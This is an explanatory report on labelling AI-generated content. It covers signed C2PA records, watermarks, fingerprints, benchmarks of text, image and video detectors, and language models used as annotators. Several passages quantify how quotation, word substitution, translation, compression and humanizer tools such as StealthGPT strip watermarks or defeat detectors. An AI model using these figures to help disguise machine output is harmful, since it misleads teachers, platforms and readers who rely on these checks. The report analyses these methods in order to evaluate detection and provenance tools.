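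Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, pointed out that most people cannot test a text for Claude's mark, and that the labs restrict access to their detectors and keys. OpenAI says it does so because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access also makes the mark harder to remove, since anyone with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a text until the mark disappears. A parent, teacher or reader therefore usually gets no benefit from a text watermark unless somebody with access checks the text for them.

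Labelling is further along for images and audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company puts both C2PA records and Google's SynthID watermark into its images, and that it extended SynthID to supported audio in July. A public web page checks for both the records and the watermark. Claude attaches signed records to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, and Anthropic offers a free checker for them.

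### What a signed record proves

A C2PA record, or manifest, contains statements about a file's origin and edits, along with a hash, a short string of characters that the signing program computes from the file's content. Even a slight change to the content changes the hash. The program signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and a certificate from a recognised authority links that key to a named signer.

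Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, set out what a validator then has to check:

1. The file contains a signed record.
2. The signature is genuine, and the signer's certificate is valid and on a trusted list.
3. The hash of the file, computed afresh, matches the hash in the record.

If all three checks succeed, the file is the one that the signer signed, and nobody has changed the record since. But the signer may have put false statements in the record, or added it to an old file and got the file's history wrong. Young and colleagues state that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and that how much to trust it depends on the signer.

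In the flood example, if a resident's camera signed a photograph of a real flood in another country, the record would be valid even though the caption "Our town this morning" was false. But the record would also include the time of capture. For the five-year-old news photograph, that date would contradict "this morning". This only helps with photographs from cameras that sign their pictures, such as the recent Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon models that Young and colleagues name.

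Signing on a camera is less secure than signing in a data centre. The operator of an online image generator can protect its keys and knows how each picture was made, but the owner of a camera or phone may tamper with it. Young and colleagues therefore do not place high confidence in records from conventional offline devices. They want manufacturers to keep the signing process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware, and they want certificates to show how secure the signing device was.

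### Microsoft's sixty combinations

A company can combine a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the general appearance of a picture or the sound of a recording. Unlike a C2PA hash, it usually stays the same after a small change to the file, so the company can look it up in a database of its past output without having to attach anything to the file.

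Young and colleagues asked what a checker could conclude if a company used all three. They assumed that the company generated and signed the file online and stored a copy of the signed record, and that the watermark and the fingerprint both led back to that copy. They then listed the outcomes that known attacks and errors could produce, and arrived at 60 combinations. Their appendix gives a confidence level for each, and the levels add up as follows:

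| Confidence | Combinations | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The attached record is valid (16), or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file (4) |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored record, but its hash does not match the file |
| Lowest | 18 | The fingerprint matches an entry in the database, but the watermark gives no usable result |
| Cannot be asserted | 12 | No usable record, watermark or fingerprint |

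Forty of the 60 combinations fall short of high confidence. The combinations are not equally likely, so the share of files that would get a high-confidence result need not be a third. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until signed records become more common. They did not run a set of real files through the tools, so the study analyses what each result can justify but does not measure how often it occurs.

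All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on an exact hash match. A watermark helps here when the attached record is missing but the content is unchanged, because it leads the checker to the stored copy. If someone has compressed or cropped the picture, the hash no longer matches and confidence drops to low, even if the watermark is still readable. The checker then has good reason to think the picture came from the company's system, but cannot tell how it has changed since.

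Young and colleagues advise tools for the public to consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may trust less certain ones too much. A small change can alter what a picture means without altering its fingerprint. If somebody uses an AI tool to retouch one corner of a real photograph, a checker that only reads the watermark may report the whole photograph as AI-generated. Such mistakes can happen without an attacker, though attackers can also exploit them. A valid signed record can show where the edit was made and sometimes include a thumbnail of the original.

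They think journalists and forensic investigators should still get the weaker signals, because these users weigh them alongside other evidence. They also acknowledge that people who often see verified records may come to distrust footage that lacks one, such as a witness's recording of a human rights abuse. Tools may then have to display "provenance cannot be asserted" as a separate result.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in a standard of proof that only C2PA records can meet. The argument for the exact match is still sound, because neither a watermark nor a fingerprint can establish that a file is unchanged. But showing only high-confidence results leaves the public with no answer about most pictures.

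### What ordinary handling does to marks

Signed records are the easiest to lose. OpenAI lists screenshots, format conversions, resizing, uploads and downloads among the things that can strip or break them, and some social media platforms remove them during upload. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its change to the record and sign it again, but any other program leaves the file with a record that no longer matches it or with no record at all.

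Image watermarks survive more than metadata does because they are in the pixels. OpenAI describes them as more durable through changes such as screenshots, and Young and colleagues state that they survive most data processing. Both note that a watermark holds less information than metadata, often just an identifier. Young and colleagues add that black-and-white images lack robust watermarking techniques, and that watermarking a file several times increases detection errors. Fingerprinting works well after compression or small crops, but it cannot recognise one part of a picture in a different setting, so a tight crop may prevent a match.

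Quotation is probably the most common form of damage to text watermarks. If someone copies 100 words from the 1,000-word toy text, the typical z-value falls from 3.8 to 1.2.

Light editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. SynthID-Text takes its seed from the previous four tokens, so one changed word spoils its own score and those of the next four. If someone replaces a tenth of the words at random, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores remain intact, and the toy text's z-value falls to 2.2. If they replace a quarter, 24% remain intact and the z-value falls to 0.9, too low to pass any sensible threshold. OpenAI measured a similar loss with textGrain, whose detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

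Translation can remove a watermark or add one. Putting Claude's text through another company's translator replaces every word, which removes Claude's mark. When Claude translates an article that a person wrote, it chooses every word, so the translation carries its mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their press releases could add an AI signature to them. The warning fits translation well, but after a light clean-up the mark would usually be too faint to detect.

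### What a found or missing mark tells a reader

A text watermark that passes a strict threshold is good evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words, whether it was writing, translating or heavily editing. The mark does not identify the user. Mistral's detector may flag a whole document even if AI wrote only part of it. In the toy version, a document with 1,000 marked words and 1,000 human-written words would typically have a z-value of 2.7, above the 1% threshold, so the detector would usually flag it.

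A missing mark is weaker evidence that a person wrote a text if the text may have been edited. Suppose a reader thinks a 200-token psychology passage is equally likely to have come straight from a marked OpenAI model or from a person. If the detector finds no mark, the chance that it came from the model falls from 50% to about 17%. If the author may have changed a quarter of the words, the detection rate drops to 17%, and the chance falls only to about 46%. OpenAI's public page for checking images and audio accordingly draws no conclusion when it finds no mark.

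Even an unedited passage with no OpenAI watermark may have come from Claude, Gemini or a model with no watermark. Each company has its own key and may use a different method, so its detector cannot read the others' text watermarks. This is less of a problem for signed records, because any C2PA tool can read any company's record. OpenAI limited its checker to OpenAI content at launch, although it hopes to support checks across the industry.

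A teacher who wanted to rule out every major chatbot would have to check each company's detector, and the false positives would add up. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, about 10% of human texts would get at least one flag, or about 1% if each detector's rate were 0.1%. Dathathri and colleagues add that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people download and run themselves. If someone turns off the watermarking in such a model, none of the ten detectors can identify its text by a watermark.

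## Tests of AI detectors

Detectors can still classify text that has no watermark. Their accuracy depends on their design and the kind of text.

### How text detectors work

Many text detectors are classifiers trained on human and AI texts, ideally in pairs on the same topic. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers on human and AI answers to the same questions. They first matched the answers for length so that the classifiers couldn't just learn that AI answers tend to be longer. On unseen answers from the same collection, every classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All of them did worse on a second collection with different questions and a different AI model.

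A classifier learns whatever separates its training texts, which may have little to do with AI. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained one on Czech texts, and it correctly labelled 72% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren as human. The essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42%. They suspect the model had learned to treat any rare character as a sign of human writing.

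The other main design needs no paired examples. It measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, because chatbots tend to choose words that such models find probable. For a text of *N* tokens, the usual measure is the entropy:

entropy = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it).

Perplexity is the exponential of this entropy. In Al Ali and colleagues' data, human-written Czech, mostly from newspapers and magazines, had an average entropy of 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of it averaged 2.14. The perplexities are about 27 and 8.5, so predicting the next token was about as uncertain as choosing among 27 equally likely options for the human text and 8.5 for the AI text.

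But entropy also depends on genre. Human-written Wikipedia articles averaged only 2.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that flagged everything below 2.72, halfway between the two averages for the press texts, would wrongly flag about 2% of the human press texts and about 86% of the human Wikipedia articles.

More refined methods compare probabilities instead of using them directly. DetectGPT checks whether small changes to a text make it less probable, which happens more often with AI text. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two related language models give the same text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four that directly scored predictability flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none.

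Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for stylistic patterns, but the companies keep their training data and default thresholds private, so outsiders have to test the detectors as black boxes.

### The University of Chicago benchmark

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and one open detector, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on text from its 2019 model GPT-2. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a passage of similar length on the same topic.

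For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the score threshold that maximised the share of AI texts caught minus the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The table gives the false positive rate, then the highest false negative rate among the four models.

| Genre (average length of human passages) | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |
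| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Blogs (199) | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| News (460) | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Novels (967) | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |

The open detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on genre. All three commercial tools did far better and made most of their errors on short texts.

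These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring. A teacher or moderator has no such labelled texts to tune on. With a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre, OriginalityAI missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, and its false positive rate was 0.1%. The single threshold had little effect on Pangram and GPTZero, neither of which missed more than 3% of any model's text.

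Passages under 50 words, about the length of many social media posts, were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the short human passages in any genre and usually missed few of the AI ones, but it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's short news items, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those two percentages probably come from only nine items, since every rate for short news is a multiple of one ninth. OriginalityAI gave no score for some of the short passages.

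The researchers also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Depending on the genre and model, GPTZero then missed 26% to 77% of the passages, OriginalityAI missed 2% to 21%, and Pangram missed at most 5%. Pangram may not do as well against other humanizers. In a 2026 test, a later version of Pangram missed about 97% of abstracts rewritten with a different humanizer, Undetectable AI.

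### Fixing the tolerable error first

A university that might accuse a student will tolerate a different false positive rate than a shop filtering product reviews, so Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap. The institution decides the highest rate it can accept, sets each detector's threshold to stay within it, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. The ranges below cover the four language models.

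| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Pangram misses | OriginalityAI misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

With false positives capped at 0.5%, GPTZero missed 100% of AI text. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, it wrongly flagged the same 0.71% of human passages (14 of 1,992). It presumably gave those 14 its highest score, so no threshold could clear them without also clearing the AI texts. An institution with a 0.5% cap therefore could not use GPTZero, but one with a 1% cap could. The open detector missed at least 99% of AI text even at a 1% cap.

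The benchmark cannot reliably test very strict caps on false positives. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at a threshold of 0.5, but that result is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.15%. For a university that checks 100,000 essays a year, that could mean 150 false accusations. The human passages also came from public collections, so detector companies may have already used some of them as examples of human writing.

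### Flags on recent academic abstracts

The human passages in the Chicago benchmark were all several years old. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on both old and new writing, using 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

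Nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI, so the flags could be false positives, correct detections of undisclosed AI use, or a mixture of both.

The detectors flagged none of the 306 old abstracts, which suggests that most of their other flags are correct. If their false positive rate on academic abstracts were above about 1%, they would probably have flagged at least one. At 1%, only about three of Pangram's 50 flags would be wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found a similar jump in flags among 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. By 2025 GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI.

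Some flags may be false positives, because a false positive rate measured on old writing may not hold for new writing. People who read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it, and a detector may have seen the old abstracts in training. Pangram also flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that long words and standard academic vocabulary went with higher scores, so the detectors may be less reliable on prose in the humanities. But no theology or political science abstract from 2013 to 2015 was flagged, so vocabulary alone cannot explain the differences between fields, and some fields may use AI more.

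Part of the difficulty is that AI use ranges from drafting to polishing. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to refine the old abstracts, giving it only the abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. Karr and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for editing that many universities allow, but their prompt asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that detectors flagged 75–85% of letters to a dermatology journal after AI had polished them for readability. Some of the flagged recent abstracts may therefore contain a researcher's own ideas and findings in a chatbot's wording.

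If a detector flags a share *q* of texts, has a false positive rate *f* and a false negative rate *n*, the share that really involved AI is

(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *n* − *f*).

Pangram flagged 14.9% of recent abstracts (*q*). If it makes no false positives and misses 2.6% of AI texts, as it did when Gemini wrote new abstracts from the old articles, about 15% of recent abstracts involved AI. If authors used AI only for polishing, which Pangram missed 36% of the time, the share rises to 23%. The 15% estimate falls to 11% if Pangram wrongly flags 5% of modern human abstracts, and to zero if it wrongly flags 14.9%.

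An experiment could measure the missing false positive and detection rates. Researchers in the same four fields would write new abstracts in recorded sessions, with each researcher randomly assigned to use no AI or to use it only for grammar, for polishing or for a full draft. The organisers would run every abstract through one fixed version of each detector. The share flagged in the group without AI would be the false positive rate for current human writing, and the share flagged in each other group would be the detection rate for that kind of use. Until somebody does this, the 14.9% flag rate cannot be read as either an error rate or an estimate of AI use.

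### Text that people and AI wrote together

Detector companies have added a third category for mixed writing. GPTZero estimates the probability that a document is human-written, AI-written or mixed, picks the most probable category, and gives a low, medium or high confidence level. If AI has rewritten a human's text, GPTZero counts it as AI-written. Pangram uses similar categories.

Detectors are least reliable when they label text "mixed", which is a problem for any platform that wants to label posts "partly AI". Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" labels in their main analysis. When they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, the share of pre-ChatGPT essays wrongly flagged rose about tenfold. Pangram's false positive rate also rose considerably when "mixed" counted as AI use.

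Stray text in a file can also change a detector's verdict. Isley and colleagues removed headers and copied-in essay questions before running the detectors, which changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An admissions office that uploaded the documents as received would have had those 865 essays flagged as AI.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark to measure what happens when AI rewrites human work. They took 1,800 human news articles, stories and web pages, and had four small open models write new texts, rewrite the human ones, and rewrite their own. They then fixed the false positive rate at 1% and measured how much each detector caught:

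| Detector | AI writes the text | AI rewrites its own text | AI rewrites a human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

The models also changed the human texts more than their own, so Perrone and Romano cannot attribute the whole difference to where the text came from. Still, a detector that catches over 90% of text written entirely by AI may miss most human work that AI has rewritten. All three detectors are open tools. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged most of the rewritten abstracts.

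Whether a missed rewrite is an error depends on what the label means. Binoculars failed badly on the rewritten texts if "AI-generated" means that AI chose the words, whereas Pangram's flags on polished abstracts are mistakes if it means that AI supplied the content. Most benchmarks don't state which meaning their correct answers assume. Perrone and Romano cite work by Dycke and colleagues, who explicitly set a minimum share of AI-written tokens for a document to count as AI. Dycke and colleagues also logged real sessions of people writing with a language model, and found that artificially mixed benchmark texts misrepresent how much of such writing comes from AI and how often authorship switches.

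### Non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays tended to have low perplexity, since a writer with a limited vocabulary makes more predictable word choices. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their word choice.

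The result became a standard argument against detectors, but it comes from 2023 tools and a lopsided comparison between exam essays and school essays. Al Ali and colleagues reran the same essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector, which flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with entropy, so something other than predictability must explain the gap.

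Tests in Czech found no consistent bias against non-native writers. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native-speaking pupils. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of the 29 non-native essays and one of the 29 native ones. Non-native Czech was less predictable to a language model than native Czech, because grammatical mistakes are hard to predict and Czech grammar offers many chances to make them.

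Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram and likewise found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Their applicants were applying to a selective programme and probably wrote better English than the average TOEFL candidate. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025), however, found that errors by GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on academic abstracts fell disproportionately on non-native authors and some disciplines.

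Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Since the research and its author stayed the same, a detector that responded only to AI should have scored both versions nearly the same. Instead, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered the MAGE classifier's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing firm that supplied the manuscripts. The study also has no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it is better evidence of sensitivity to style than of bias.

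The best commercial detectors therefore seem to have lost most of the bias found in 2023, at least for proficient writers, but institutions cannot assume the same of free tools. Even an unbiased detector can affect groups unequally. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, and Isley and colleagues attribute the difference to international applicants using AI more.

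### Images, audio and video from real platforms

Most image detectors are classifiers too. Some look for faint regularities that generators leave in the pixels when they enlarge or denoise a picture, and others are small classifiers trained on the output of a large vision model. Audio detectors analyze the raw waveform or how its frequencies change over time. Video detectors can also look for inconsistent motion between frames, and some newer ones use a vision-language model to produce a verdict and an explanation.

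These detectors often score almost perfectly in the laboratory, partly because of flaws in the test collections. If the real and generated pictures differ in compression or resolution, a detector can learn that difference instead of signs of AI generation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that this problem distorts results on GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures.

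In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had come across online. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, including X, TikTok and Instagram. During 2024, users had flagged every item as possibly AI-made, either on social media or by sending it to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. A team of seven traced sources and looked for signs of manipulation to decide which items were fake.

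The AUROC of open detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size takes a nearly perfect detector down to about the level of guessing. Without retraining, the highest AUROC of any open detector was 0.58.

Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. The best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time, while three open detectors retrained on part of the new data reached 61–69%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned one of those three and raised its accuracy to 81%, so part of the gap between open and commercial tools came from poor tuning.

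Chandra and colleagues' items are probably harder than the average post, because people mostly submitted what they could not judge themselves. For some audio, the team relied partly on commercial detectors to decide what was fake, which favours similar detectors. They also removed pictures without realistic human faces, so the test would not have included a generated picture of an empty flooded street. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports a smaller but still large shortfall on political deepfakes from social media, where the best AUROC was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video.

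Newer video generators have made AI-made videos harder to detect. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake, including crime, disaster and war scenes. To imitate reposting, they compressed each video between 1 and 20 times, using settings measured on real uploads to six platforms. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. Human viewers were right on 55% of a 22-clip sample, no better than if they had called every clip fake.

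The detectors failed for two separate reasons. One detector, Skyra-RL, fell from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.63 on the new generators and subjects before any compression. Another, WaveRep, fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of compression, which erased the faint traces it relied on. The test covered only detectors with public code, and the researchers generated the fakes themselves, so it does not measure how commercial tools perform on fakes in circulation. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) examined a scenario close to the flood example, in which a generator makes a fake continuation from the first frame of a real crisis video. It too concluded that current methods cannot reliably detect realistic fakes.

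### What benchmarks cannot show

Researchers choose the share of AI items in a benchmark. Liu and colleagues used 70%, and each comparison in the Chicago benchmark had equal numbers of human and AI passages. Nobody knows the share on a platform, so a benchmark can supply a detector's error rates but not the chance that a particular flag there is right.

Detectors may also do worse on text from new models. Plagramme missed 1% of Czech text from GPT-4o mini and 35% of text from Llama 3.1, an open model that Plagramme's developers had perhaps not used in training. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text from four 2025 models, and detectors that did well on those may not do well on later ones.

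Detectors also change. Isley and colleagues used version 3.1 of Pangram, Karr and colleagues used 3.2, and the Chicago benchmark used a release from May 2025, so their results are for different versions. An update can fix or introduce errors, and the same essay may get a different verdict a month later. Developers can also train on a benchmark once it is public. Liu and colleagues guard against this by keeping the correct answers on their own server and returning only overall scores. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to go out of date and call for regular public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, so that users can reset their thresholds.

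## Tests of automatic content labelling

Researchers who test an AI-text detector usually know which texts AI wrote, because they generated those texts themselves. Labels such as "appeal to fear" or "missing context" can't be checked this way. The best available standard is the judgement of careful readers, who often disagree about the same post.

### From a post to a label

For a label that needs only the post itself, a typical procedure has five steps:

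1. Someone writes a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. The entry for "appeal to fear" might require that a post use a threat to push readers towards an opinion or an action, so that simply reporting a danger would not count.
2. The program sends a language model the codebook and the post.
3. The model returns a label and a reason, such as the sentence that meets the definition.
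4. The operator sets a threshold. For example, the program can put the post to ten models and keep the label only if nine of them choose it.
5. The platform shows the label, preferably with the reason.

To label whether a claim is true, the program must also search for evidence and compare the claim with it. An AI note writer first has to choose which posts to work on. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest giving priority to posts that are likely to reach many people or that users have flagged.

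Weighing the evidence involves several separate judgements. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, a benchmark of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, break it into four questions. Here they are for the old news photograph with the caption "Our town this morning":

1. Is the picture authentic? Yes, a photographer took it.
2. Does the post present it in the right context? No, it shows another country five years ago.
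3. Is the claim true?
4. Does the post leave out something that changes the impression it gives?

The procedure stops at question 2 because a "no" there is enough to mark the post as misleading. Rothermel and colleagues score each answer from −1 to +1, where 0 means the evidence is inconclusive. The overall score is the lowest score on questions 2 to 4. Authenticity does not affect it, so an AI picture with an honest caption is not marked down for being AI-made.

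### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label the same posts will sometimes agree by luck, especially if the label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a program each mark 10 of 100 posts as an appeal to fear, and 5 of those posts are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% of the posts. If each had picked 10 posts at random, they would have agreed on about 82% (1% marked by both and 81% by neither). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had marked 50 posts and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

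Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the customary scale, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reproduces, 0.41–0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61–0.80 is substantial, and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing for three or more coders.

In *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two people sorted 100 replies by Grok, the AI assistant on X, according to whether Grok had judged a post true, false or mixed, or had given no verdict. The two people agreed on 84% of the replies (κ = 0.76), and a Claude model agreed with each of them on 74% (κ about 0.60). Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a verdict was mixed. When both labellers being compared chose true or false, the two people agreed 99% of the time, and the model agreed with each of them 96–97% of the time.

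### Easy and hard labels

Content labels tend to get harder as they require more outside evidence or more judgement about readers.

| Kind of label | Example for a post about the flood | What the labeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or genre | "Weather", "eyewitness report" | Usually the post alone |
| Tone or persuasive technique | "Appeal to fear" | The post, and a judgement about how it works on readers |
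| Missing context | "This photograph is five years old" | Outside evidence, and a judgement about which omission matters |
| Truth | "The river gauge shows a normal level" | Outside evidence that settles the claim |

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how well people agree on labels that need only the text. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies. For each concept, all three labelled the same 100 texts without discussing difficult cases. The table shows seven of the concepts.

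| Concept | Average agreement between two coders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 93% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 86% | 0.64 |
| Moral rhetoric | 85% | 0.46 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

The coders agreed on "commercial issues" more often than on "finance", but alpha is much lower for "commercial issues" because few texts were about them, which made chance agreement high. On emotive rhetoric, the coders did no better than chance. The order of difficulty has exceptions. Negative campaigning had the highest agreement even though it concerns tone, and the topic of commercial issues had little agreement beyond chance. A precise definition may therefore matter more than the kind of label.

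### Language models as annotators

Nakamura and colleagues gave the same instructions to 13 language models. On the seven concepts where the three human coders agreed most, the coders' average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven concepts, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models agreed with the coders more closely than 165 paid crowd workers did.

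Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable concepts, the models' agreement with one coder was about 0.89 when the other two coders agreed with each other, but only 0.66 when those two disagreed. A model that differs from one person on a hard text may therefore be no more wrong than a second person would be, though this doesn't show that either is right. The human coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team might set a higher standard.

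Part of the disagreement came from vague instructions. A clearer codebook for "an adversary's domestic politics" raised agreement among the human labellers from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models agreed with the humans at 0.54–0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer rules. Even with good rules, some texts remain ambiguous. The models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts the humans disagreed on, so a labeller can leave posts unlabelled when the models disagree.

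Models do not match people on every task. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested whether models could find features such as singing and marching in ethnographic texts. Human coders agreed almost perfectly on singing (κ = 0.92), but the models' average F1 score was 0.57. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Most models flagged features too often, and some small ones flagged them in nearly every text.

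### Conclusions that depend on the model

Regulators and researchers also use labels in bulk, for instance to find out whether one party's posts appeal to fear more often than another's. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such conclusions hold when a model replaces the human annotators (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, checking whether each difference was statistically significant with the human labels and with the models' labels.

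The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest ones about half the time. Each figure averages the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. Baumann and colleagues call the problem LLM hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination of the two produced a significant difference in 94% of cases where there was no real one, and at least one reversed the difference in 68% of cases where it was real.

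Even a highly accurate model can create a false difference between groups. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two groups appeal to fear, and a model flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other posts in group A and 6% of those in group B, perhaps because group B uses more slang. The model is right about 96% of the time, but it flags 11.8% of group A's posts and 15.4% of group B's. With 1,000 posts per group, that difference is statistically significant, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that group B relies more on fear.

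Using 100 human labels alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined them with the model's labels without a statistical correction. However, such a small sample can miss real differences. More detailed prompts and prompts with examples did little to reduce the risk of false findings. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose models and prompts in advance and to report every combination they try.

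The strongest models Baumann and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Labels from a second team of human annotators would presumably overturn some conclusions too, particularly borderline ones, so the 31% is probably not all due to using a model. But they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the models labelled an easier set than they would on a platform.

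### Language models as fact-checkers

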